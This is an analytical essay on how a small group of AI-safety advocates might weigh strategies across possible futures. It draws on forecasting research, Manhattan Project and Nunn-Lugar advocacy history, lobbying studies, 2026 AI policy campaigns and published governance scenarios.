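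Several commenters on Ladish's post objected that card players can often work out what their outs are, but advocates can't. People who plan around the outs they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed. One commenter added that if one of the outs is that the position is less bad than it looks, ordinary sensible play nearly always beats a gamble. This could be true for the six, since their government programme would rank first if it did 5 units of good under state control instead of 4.

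Drastic plans can also do harm in the futures their advocates disregard. Suppose the unlikely future has a 10% chance of occurring, and a plan raises the chance of success there from 50% to 60%. If the plan also antagonises people whose help is essential in the likely future, the chance of success there might fall from 2% to 0.5%. The overall chance of success would then drop from 6.8% to 6.45%. Another commenter expected that a hundred people, each betting on the futures where success is possible, would work at cross-purposes. Advocates counting on responsible companies might lobby against government control while others, counting on a responsible government, lobbied for it.

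Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, disagreed with Yudkowsky about the starting point. Karnofsky thought that the arrival of advanced AI could go many ways, which is when extra effort is worth most, and that flawed safety measures might be enough, just as a bednet with holes can still prevent malaria. On the success curve, they disagree about P. If the likely future has a 20% chance of success instead of 2%, it scores 0.144, almost six times as much as the unlikely future, so advocates don't need to look for outs.

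*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, written partly in response to the 2022 essay, argues against adopting Yudkowsky's pessimism on trust. It claims that his older confident beliefs about technology either turned out to be wrong or, if still unresolved, look overconfident. Planners who use a figure like 2% therefore need a better reason than his authority, though this doesn't show that he was wrong about AI safety.

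Karnofsky also suspected that belief in a coming miracle suits people who enjoy research and dislike public relations, because it makes research almost the only thing that matters. The six should be just as suspicious if they conclude that success is possible only in a future where their friends are in charge.

### Assumptions that multiply

One convenient assumption may do little damage, but people seldom stop at one. Yudkowsky described how someone encounters an unwelcome claim, reasons that their cause is lost if the claim is true, and so assumes it is false. They then do the same with the next claim, usually without keeping count. If five independent assumptions each have a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 3% (0.5⁵ = 0.031). Yudkowsky wrote that expected value could justify at most one such assumption.

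A single estimate can also contain unstated assumptions. Suppose the group's company programme does its 10 units of good in the company-led future only if three things happen: one of the two companies where the group has friends builds AGI first, the friends still work there, and the company's leaders follow the policy their staff have written. If each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that the future is company-led and all three happen is about 3% (0.25 × 0.5³). That future then adds 0.31 to the programme's expected value instead of 2.5.

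Multiplying 50% by itself is right only if the assumptions are independent. Often, one assumption holding makes the next more likely. For example, a company that takes its safety policy seriously has probably also kept the people who wrote it. If the first of five assumptions has a 50% chance, and each later one has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all five hold is about 20%. A planner who treated them as five independent 50% chances would get about 3%, which is too low by a factor of more than six.

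Ladish separates convenient assumptions from things that have to go right in any future where humanity survives, and thinks it reasonable to work on one of the latter even if the others may not go right. Comparing the effect of each on the value of plans supports this. If every plan fails unless companies can stop thieves from copying their models, and there is a 50% chance that they can, the value of every plan halves and the ranking stays the same. An assumption with the same odds that only one plan needs halves the value of that plan alone.

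### Why the best-looking option usually disappoints

A planner searching for winnable futures compares many rough estimates and picks the highest. That option may be the best one, or it may just be the one whose value was most overestimated. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse. It arises even if no individual estimate is biased.

Suppose four programmes would each do exactly 2 units of good, and the group's estimates have a typical error (a standard deviation) of 1. The highest of the four estimates will average about 3, so if the group chooses that programme, it should expect a third less good than it estimated. With a hundred such programmes, the highest estimate averages about 4.5. Similarly, the more futures a planner considers when looking for one where success seems possible, the more the highest estimate is likely to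 overstate the good that can be done.

The correction pulls each estimate towards the average for programmes of its kind, and pulls rough estimates harder. If s is the spread of true values around that average and e is the typical error of the estimate:

corrected estimate = average + (estimate − average) × s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Suppose the true values of programmes average 2 units with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 6 with a standard error of 3 keeps a tenth of its distance from the average and shrinks to 2.4. An estimate of 3.5 with a standard error of 0.5 keeps four fifths of its distance and shrinks to 3.2, so the programme with the lower estimate is the better choice. The less precise estimate would have to be above 14 for its programme to be the better choice.

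The group's scores are so close together that the correction could easily reorder them. Suppose similar programmes average 3 units with a spread of 1, and the typical error is 3 for the tail programme, 1 for the government and company programmes, and 0.5 for the broad one. The broad programme then leads with 3.32, followed by company at 3.23, tail at 3.05 and government at 3.03. But if similar programmes average 4 units, all four estimates are below average and the correction raises them. It raises the least certain estimate most, which puts the tail programme first at 3.95. So the six need some idea of what comparable programmes have achieved before they can tell whether the correction will raise or lower their estimates.

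The formula also assumes that true values follow a bell curve. If a few programmes do a hundred times as much good as the rest, a very high estimate is more believable, and the formula shrinks it too far.

Yudkowsky recommended a far harsher discount. He wrote that in an untested field like AI safety, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working has none, and even a plan he thought was sure to work might have only a 50% chance. He gave no data for these figures. Karnofsky observed that most successful human ventures look like a mess from close up. This counts against Yudkowsky's figures, because a rule that strict would have rejected many of those ventures at the start.

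### How well people judge rare events

None of these corrections helps if the probability assigned to the future is badly wrong. The largest test of such probabilities is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It covered threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which organised it, counts 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-range forecasting questions).

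The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* puts the experts' estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the superforecasters' at 0.38%, an almost eightfold difference. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

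The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by September 2025. AI progressed much faster than both groups had expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
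| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but the same rapid improvement in AI models drove all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

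Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule. A planner should therefore pool several people's estimates rather than look for the best judge.

We can't tell from these scores whose view of the long-term risks is better. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of existential risk. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that forecasting tournaments suit this subject poorly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for long-term events are hard to find.

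Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports a survey of the participants after the tournament, which suggests that some of their small probabilities depended on the wording of the question. One question asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as world output rising more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year. The AI experts' median answer was 15%. Another asked whether output would ever rise that fast by 2100, and their median was 5%. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The superforecasters were inconsistent in the same direction, with 3.8% and 3%. Perhaps many people skipped the definition and answered a vaguer question about AI.

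The format of a number also affects how large a risk seems. In experiments with 975 adults, *1-in-X bias* found that people judge a health risk to be higher when they see it as, say, 1 in 12 than as 3 in 36. *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap* (Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2020) discusses a broader pattern, whose causes remain unclear. People seem to overweight rare events when they read about them and underweight them when they learn about them from experience. The six know about seizures of power from reading, while a career official has worked through decades without one, and this difference alone could lead them to disagree about the 5%.

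The six also cannot find out whether they are good at estimating probabilities this small. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 5% probability happen about 5% of the time. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows that forecasts can pass the standard test of calibration and still be unreliable for extreme outcomes. Rare events also provide little data. If a forecaster's "5%" events really happen 3% of the time, a hundred forecasts will produce about three events instead of five, a difference that chance could easily explain. No realistic test could therefore show whether the group's 5% is accurate enough to compare with the 4.9% break-even point.

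### Checks before betting on an unlikely future

A few checks would catch most of these errors, and the six could do them all in an afternoon.

1. List everything that has to go right, give each item a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have gone right, and multiply. Someone outside the group should add to the list, because the people who designed a plan tend to leave out steps that seem obvious to them.

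2. Score the plan in the futures it ignores, including any harm. If the company programme antagonised officials and so did no good under state control, instead of 1 unit, its expected value would fall from 3.45 to 2.75 and it would come last.

3. Ask whether people with different contacts would pick the same future. Six former civil servants might call state control winnable and company control hopeless. If so, both groups are describing whom they know, and each should leave the other's future to the other.

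4. Estimate the key probability in several forms: as a percentage, as a number of cases in a thousand, and for two different deadlines. If the answers conflict, the group should widen its range until it covers them all.

5. Repeat the calculation with the figures of someone who disagrees. An eightfold range centred on 5%, as wide as the tournament's gap on AI extinction, runs from about 1.8% to 14%. The tail programme scores 1.6 at the bottom of that range and 9.0 at the top, while the company programme stays between 3.3 and 3.8. With a range that wide, the six should put some money into the tail programme but not all of it.

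## Evidence on how far advocates can move governments

The six advocates estimated that their government programme would do only 4 units of good in the state-led future because they doubted they could persuade officials, though they had never tried. Two kinds of evidence can help them decide whether 4 is too high or too low. Scientists working for the US government during the Second World War tried to persuade officials twice within a year, and political scientists have since tracked large samples of ordinary policy disputes to see who won.

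### Scientists inside the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the clearest historical example of staff on a government-led project objecting to how the government meant to use the result. On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials under Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. A group of scientists led by the physicist James Franck at the project's Chicago laboratory then argued against this in a report. They warned that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years and that American cities would be especially vulnerable. They recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited area first, to improve the chances of an international agreement.

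Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so he left the report with an assistant. The physicist Arthur Compton wrote in an attached note that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. Four days later, the committee's scientific advisers wrote that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Eugene Rabinowitch, the report's main writer, later recalled feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists.

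The physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago tried a petition instead. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first seen the terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them. Szilard gave the petition to Compton, and it went up the chain of command to General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and kept the petition until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, according to the Nuclear Museum, and Truman never saw it.

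Groves also polled the Chicago scientists. Only 15% wanted the most effective military use of the bomb, while 46% preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* reports that someone manipulated the figures to suggest that 87% favoured some military use.

Truman never read the petition, so it didn't affect his decision, and we can't tell from its failure whether the argument would have persuaded him. The Franck Report's influence is less certain. Nobody knows whether Stimson read it, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), it is unclear how much the administration discussed it.

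The scientists finished their report ten days after the committee had reached its conclusion, and their only route to the president was through people who wanted to stop them. Both obstacles would probably recur in a secret AI project.

### The fight over the May-Johnson bill

Many of the same scientists had much more success a few months later, when they campaigned over who should control atomic energy in peacetime. Army lawyers had drafted the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the military a large role and imposed heavy penalties for revealing secrets. On October 3, 1945, Truman urged Congress to pass it. Groves testified for it, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led wartime science. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that even Oppenheimer and Fermi found it acceptable.

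Representative May allowed one day of hearings. The scientists protested, won a second day, and used it to testify against the bill. According to the science writer Garisto, by the end of October scientists at the project's four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large trade union federation supported them. The scientists also founded what is now the Federation of American Scientists, which began with a small office and one secretary.

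Truman withdrew his support for the bill by the end of November. In December Brien McMahon, a first-term senator, introduced a rival bill close to what the scientists wanted, and in August 1946 Truman signed a revised version as the Atomic Energy Act. It put a civilian commission in charge of developing nuclear technology for military and peaceful uses.

The scientists had asked for civilian control, less secrecy and international control of atomic weapons. They got civilian control, but they lost much of the openness they wanted in the spring of 1946, after Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press. *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how Congress then added strict secrecy rules, with penalties up to death, and a committee that gave the military an official role. International control failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspection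 or on who should disarm first.

Civilian control also weakened over time. Under Truman, the civilian commission kept almost all the country's nuclear weapons in its custody. From Eisenhower onwards, the military held nearly all of them, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

The second day of hearings was a direct response to the scientists' protests. Truman's change of mind is harder to trace to them. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that Truman's adviser John Snyder had written an analysis of the bill's faults. McMahon also wanted an issue that would make his name. But Snyder recommended a bill based on scientific expertise, and McMahon needed experts who disagreed with the Army, so the scientists probably contributed in both cases. If they had stayed quiet, the Army's bill, which had the president's support, would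 probably have passed in something like its original form.

The summer of 1945 is a useful comparison because some of the same people were involved. Szilard's skills and contacts can't have changed much between July and October. By October, however, the public knew about the bomb and admired the scientists who had built it, and Congress was deciding openly. The scientists also had to stop something in Congress, which is usually easier than stopping a military operation during a war. Any of these differences could explain the better result, but all of them suggest that advocates' influence depends heavily on where a government makes its decisions.

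### The groundwork for Nunn-Lugar

In 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart with about 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Congress responded with the Nunn-Lugar programme, which paid to secure and destroy them. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) examines how much credit philanthropists deserve.

The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, had been paying for research on avoiding nuclear war since 1983. In 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution $5 million for related work. By the autumn of 1991, a Harvard team under Ashton Carter had finished a foundation-funded study of what could happen to Soviet weapons if the state collapsed. Carter later recalled that the team had no audience in power that shared its concern.

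Senator Sam Nunn already shared it. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, he and Representative Les Aspin proposed spending defence money on humanitarian aid and help with Soviet weapons. They had to withdraw the plan in mid-November because Congress was hostile to foreign aid and the White House gave little support. The next steps took less than two weeks:

- On November 19, six days after the withdrawal, Carnegie's president brought Carter and two other experts to meet Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar. Carter and the senators' staff stayed behind to draft a bill.
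- On November 21, Carter briefed 16 senators over breakfast.
- Before the end of the month, the Senate approved the new plan by 86 votes to 8. Several senators who had opposed the earlier proposal changed sides.

By 2009 the programme had helped eliminate 7,514 nuclear warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles. Progress was slow at first, and in the 1990s a critic writing for the Cato Institute argued that the programme had achieved relatively little.

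The successful plan differed from the failed one in more than Carter's briefing. Lugar, a Republican, had joined Nunn, a Democrat; the new bill concentrated more on weapons; and Soviet officials had come to Washington to ask for help in person. Comparing the two plans therefore can't isolate the briefing's effect. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the Harvard study, though almost certainly not as quickly. So the foundations probably helped the bill pass sooner, which mattered a lot while the Soviet state was collapsing. Much of the evidence for this comes from the participants and from Carnegie, in its own publications, and both had reasons to remember the research as important.

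Nunn-Lugar shows how groundwork can prove useful when an unexpected event makes officials look for a plan, but not how often that happens. Historians rarely write about studies prepared for a crisis that never came, or briefings that changed nobody's mind. Estimating the usual effect of advocacy requires a sample that includes these failures.

### What happened to 98 lobbying issues

For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) picked lobbyists at random from official disclosure reports, giving the most active organisations a higher chance of selection, and asked each one about the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to how much the government pays clinical social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about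 four years.

| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy stayed the same on most issues. This was often a success for lobbyists, because their most common goal was to keep the existing policy. People who want something new from a government should expect a long wait. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot, so partial success did not typically bring small concessions.

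Money explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful lobbying efforts, according to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*. One reason is that rich organisations often opposed each other, and only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. On those 19, the richer side succeeded in five of the 12 cases where it wanted change and six of the seven where it wanted to keep the existing policy.

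Resources did help a little. Sides seeking change had a 17% chance of success within two years if they were at the 20th percentile in resources relative to their opponents, and a 32% chance if they were at the 80th. After four years, the researchers found no significant relationship between resources and success.

The president's position mattered much more. A change had a 24% chance of happening within two years if the administration didn't oppose it, and a 6% chance if the administration did. On the 18 issues where the administration actively defended existing policy, significant change occurred only three times in four years, and one of those came from a new president reversing the previous one. Administrations may choose fights they expect to win, so these figures could overstate their power.

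An advocacy group can therefore achieve more by finding an ally in the White House than by matching its opponents' spending. ACT UP, an AIDS campaign with no lobbyists or paid staff, was among the citizen groups that wanted African countries to get cheaper versions of patented drugs. The pharmaceutical industry opposed them, and Congress dropped a provision to allow this from a trade bill. President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order. But such victories can be short-lived. Clinton's officials restricted mine waste in 1997, and President Bush's officials lifted the restriction after he took office in 2001.

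These results allow a very rough estimate of what one organisation can add. The sample contained 2,221 major participants on 214 sides, or about ten per side. If one organisation supplied a tenth of the shift in resources that raised the chance of change by 15 percentage points, it would add about 1.5 points. If the same shift multiplied the odds by the same factor against a hostile administration, it would raise the chance from 6% to about 13%, and the organisation's share would be 0.7 points.

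The sample is better evidence about regulation than about a government-led project. Nearly all the issues involved Congress, and the researchers expected their method to miss some disputes that took place only in agencies or courts. Lobbyists would have found it even harder to mention a secret programme in an interview.

### Whose preferences become policy

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) seems to contradict Baumgartner and colleagues, as the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) pointed out. Gilens and Page took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They then compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income Americans, the views of Americans near the top of the income range, and the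 positions of powerful interest groups.

Proposals that a fifth of affluent people supported became policy about 18% of the time, compared with 45% for proposals that four fifths supported. Interest groups had a similar association with policy. A proposal had a 16% chance of becoming policy if five groups strongly opposed it and none supported it, and a 47% chance if the balance of groups was strongly in favour. Once Gilens and Page had accounted for the affluent and the interest groups, the views of people on middle incomes made almost no difference.

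Journalists took this to mean that the United States was an oligarchy. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, replied that the statistical model tends to underestimate the influence of people on middle incomes. Their views are so similar to those of the affluent that the two groups' effects are hard to separate. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of both groups took the same side on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the affluent got the outcome they wanted 53% of the time and people on middle incomes got theirs 47%. Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argued that a government following only the affluent would still do much of what everyone else wanted.

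The critics mainly dispute the finding that ordinary citizens have little influence, and their objections leave the result on interest groups largely intact. But that result is less useful to a small group than it looks, because an advocate can't turn five powerful opponents into supporters, and powerful groups may support proposals that were likely to pass anyway. The result is also compatible with Baumgartner and colleagues, since the positions of powerful groups can predict policy even if spending more money within a dispute seldom changes who wins. Gilens and Page's three factors together explain only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so most of the variation has other sources.

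### What three million dollars buys

Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2015, final version 2016) comes closest to putting a price on influence. Kang identified 538 energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008, and tracked each one across bills because Congress often moves provisions from failing bills into successful ones. Only 45 (8.4%) became law. Energy companies and trade associations spent about $608 million on lobbying in the same two years.

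Lobbying reports don't show how much a company spent on each policy, so Kang built a model in which rival coalitions of coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable energy companies spend money on a policy until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. Kang then used the model to infer how much the spending changed the policy's chances of being enacted.

On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points. Even if nobody else lobbied on the policy, a coalition would have to spend at least $3 million to change that chance by 1.2 percentage points. Yet lobbying earned average returns of 137–152%, because a typical policy was worth more than $500 million to the companies concerned. At $500 million, a 1.2-point change is worth $6 million.

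Three million dollars is also roughly the cost of employing six people for three years, on the figures used earlier for a donation to AI safety. Over two years, the group would spend about $2 million, over 12 times as much as the median company or association in Kang's data. But the top 55 spenders averaged $8.4 million each.

Kang's estimate of 1.2 points is close to the 1.5 points derived from Baumgartner and colleagues. This is mildly reassuring because the methods have little in common, but the agreement could easily be luck. Kang's figure depends on companies spending rationally, and the other depends on dividing a side's influence equally among its members. Both may also miss some of the influence advocates have earlier in the process. Kang notes that lobbyists may shape which proposals reach Congress, or deter some from appearing.

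Lobbying can matter more when a whole industry concentrates on one large bill. Lobbying on the Waxman-Markey climate bill of 2009–2010 may have lowered its chance of passing by as much as 12 percentage points. This was the combined effect of many companies, and it helped to prevent a change, which is easier than bringing one about.

### The case for spending more on AI advocacy

Some people who campaign for AI safety laws want funders to move money from research to advocacy. They count about three researchers for every advocate in US AI governance and think the ratio should be reversed. They argue that researchers already understand why companies are tempted to release risky systems too early, and that the remaining problem is to build enough political support to change the companies' incentives. Waiting wouldn't avoid a fight, since Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together already employed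 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, and it would leave advocates with less practice, which is mainly how people learn politics.

They support this with a calculation of the stakes. If a law had a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life is conservatively valued at $1 million, the law would be worth $1 trillion. Combined with Kang's estimate, this would make $3 million of lobbying worth $12 billion. Tiny changes in the odds can therefore be worth paying for. But this doesn't show that advocacy is better than research, because stakes that large would make almost any useful work on AI seem well worth its cost. To compare the two, funders need an estimate like Kang's of how much research changes the odds, and nobody has one.

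The Nunn-Lugar case supports funding both research and advocacy. Nunn had political power and was worried about Soviet weapons before he met Carter, and Carter had a detailed analysis but no way to act on it. Ten more lobbyists without a study might have achieved less than one briefing did, and the study would have achieved nothing if no one had read it. Whether the next dollar should go to research or advocacy depends on which is scarcer, and the three-to-one ratio is some evidence that advocates are scarcer in AI governance.

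### Campaigns over AI in 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, as did Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed a law with five main parts:

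- compulsory risk assessments;
- testing by outsiders;
- evaluators inside the companies;
- government power to block risky training;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

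The government has so far done much less than any of these campaigners wanted. In mid-September President Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". By the end of the month he had signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading companies, and in October he announced an AI task force. In November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. About two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

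In December, six companies promised to bring in outside auditors, a measure somewhat like the outside testing in Amodei's plan. Neither the auditors nor the companies' new internal safety teams would give officials the power to block a training run or make a company wait. They are also not the international effort the employees had requested.

No one can yet say how much the campaigns contributed to these steps. The accord came two months after the employees' letter, but that autumn a researcher also resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction, criminals made much more use of AI in cyberattacks, and the country was preparing for midterm elections. The companies may also have offered voluntary promises to avoid a law, in which case pressure from campaigners could have both produced the accord and made legislation less likely. Settling who changed Trump's tone would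 require papers from 2026 similar to Snyder's analysis, which historians can consult when they try to explain why Truman changed his mind.

The lack of a new law is weak evidence that advocates have failed. Only 4.1% of bills and joint resolutions became law in the Congress that Kang studied, and policy did not change within two years on more than two thirds of the issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied. The Sanders and Casar bill was only three months old in December. A bill that cannot pass may still affect what comes next, as the scientists' allies showed in 1945 by preparing an alternative to the Army's plan, but most failed bills have no such effect.

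In Britain too, leaders have changed what they say about AI faster than they have changed the law. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, but indicated that international principles should come before a British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

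### A leverage figure for state-led futures

The six need to convert changes in the chance of adoption into the units of their table to use this evidence. Suppose the reform they want from the government would do 300 units of good. Their original entry of 4 then means that three years of work would raise its chance of adoption by about 1.3 percentage points. That is between Kang's 1.2 and the 1.5 derived from Baumgartner and colleagues, so 4 is a reasonable figure for ordinary regulation.

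That figure is probably too high for the other forms of state control. Under soft nationalization, the group would often be asking an administration to change its own arrangements, so 0.7 points is a better guess. In a government-led project, the Franck Report and Szilard's petition suggest a figure near zero once officials have made up their minds. But some decisions about the project would still go through Congress, as decisions about atomic energy did in 1946, so 0.2 points seems more reasonable than zero.

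The table gives the increase in the chance of success, in percentage points. The averages weight each form of control by its probability, as estimated earlier.

| Form of control | Probability | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation backed by force | 20% | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Soft nationalization | 25% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Government-led project | 25% | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Average over state-led futures | 70% | 0.12 | 0.69 | 2.4 |
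| Leverage in the group's units | | 0.4 | 2.1 | 7.2 |

The low figures allow for an advantage in resources that may fade after a few years, as it did in Baumgartner and colleagues' sample. The high figures allow for another opportunity like Nunn-Lugar. If the group had a 10% chance of having the right study ready when officials suddenly needed one, and could then raise the chance of a good law by 30 percentage points, that opportunity alone would add 3 points. The 10% and 30-point figures are guesses, since nobody has counted how often such opportunities arise.

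The estimate of leverage is about 2, but its range, from near zero to 7, is too wide to settle the group's choice. At the best guess of 2.1, the government programme's expected value falls from 3.05 to 1.72, far behind the other three. The programme would need leverage above 4.6 to come first, which is well within the range. The assumption that the reform is worth 300 units matters just as much, and no study of lobbying can check it. If the reform were worth 700 units, the best guess for leverage would rise to 4.9 and the government programme would come first.

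Outsiders with modest budgets have changed what governments did, so the evidence gives the six no reason to treat state-led futures as hopeless. It does suggest that they should try to influence the rules before a government project begins, while legislators are still holding hearings, and keep a finished proposal ready for a crisis. They should also reconsider how useful their friends in the two AI companies could be. The scientists of 1945 had influence in Washington because they had built the bomb, and the people who build advanced AI may one day have influence there for the same reason. This is a further reason to think the company programme would do more than 1 unit of good under state control.

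## Scenario exercises: which policies hold up across several futures

If the six advocates get a hearing in Washington, they will have to propose policies without knowing which future to plan for. Rules that make companies publish their safety tests might be useful whether companies or governments are in charge, while a national AI project might prevent one disaster and cause another. Several organisations have written scenarios that can help tell these two kinds of policy apart, but most don't check how each policy would do in every scenario.

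### How researchers built the scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four futures, based partly on other people's writing. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction if its development continues on its current course.

- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development, and later use them.
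- **US National Project:** the US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch:** private companies build AI with little government interference, much as they do now.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** AI advances slowly because countries threaten to wreck each other's projects.

Barnett and Scher then rated how much of four dangers each future involves.

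| Future | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They conclude that only the halt carries an acceptable risk. But the ratings are their own judgements, and they seem to rate the halt as low-risk by assuming that countries agree to it and enforce it. They list the chance that countries won't do so separately, among the drawbacks. If an attempt at a halt had a 20% chance of success and otherwise left the world in Light-Touch, its overall risk would be close to Light-Touch's.

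Most of the document is a list of about 400 research questions, so it is closer to a work plan than a test of policies. MIRI has since worked on the future it prefers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a deal that would stop dangerous advances but keep today's useful AI available.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a more systematic method. Its team started with 25 features of the world and kept nine, such as whether AI at least triples the speed of AI research. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The four exclusions it describes would leave 210 combinations, so most of the further narrowing must have come from the team's judgement and comments from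 outside experts.

The team left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought these futures were plausible but less relevant to policy. As a result, the finished set of scenarios makes open models look more dangerous than the team believed they were.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the five scenarios that came out of this process, which differ mainly in how fast AI advances and how many organisations control the best systems. In "The Plateau", progress slows because developers run out of good data. In one ending, cheap local models spread and society adapts. In the other, a last big training run succeeds, a rival company releases a similar model openly, and hackers use it for a wave of attacks once its safeguards fail. Openness turns out well in the first ending but badly in the second, and governments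 have to decide whether to allow it before they know which one they are in.

The team stopped updating the scenarios in April 2025. The Plateau has AI capabilities levelling off by late 2026, which did not happen.

RAND researchers also published eight AGI scenarios in 2025, sorted by how centralised AGI development was and which countries gained power from it. They described the scenarios but did not test policies in each one. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026) came out of a workshop the Canadian think tank held with government officials.

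*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin and colleagues, 2024) compares three strategies under different assumptions about when advanced AI will arrive and how hard it will be to make safe. Cooperative development does best if AI arrives late and safety is fairly easy. Racing for a national lead looks better if time is short or the difficulty is moderate, and a worldwide moratorium looks better if safety is extremely hard. No strategy is best in every case, though the comparison relies on argument rather than simulation.

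### Resilience and optionality

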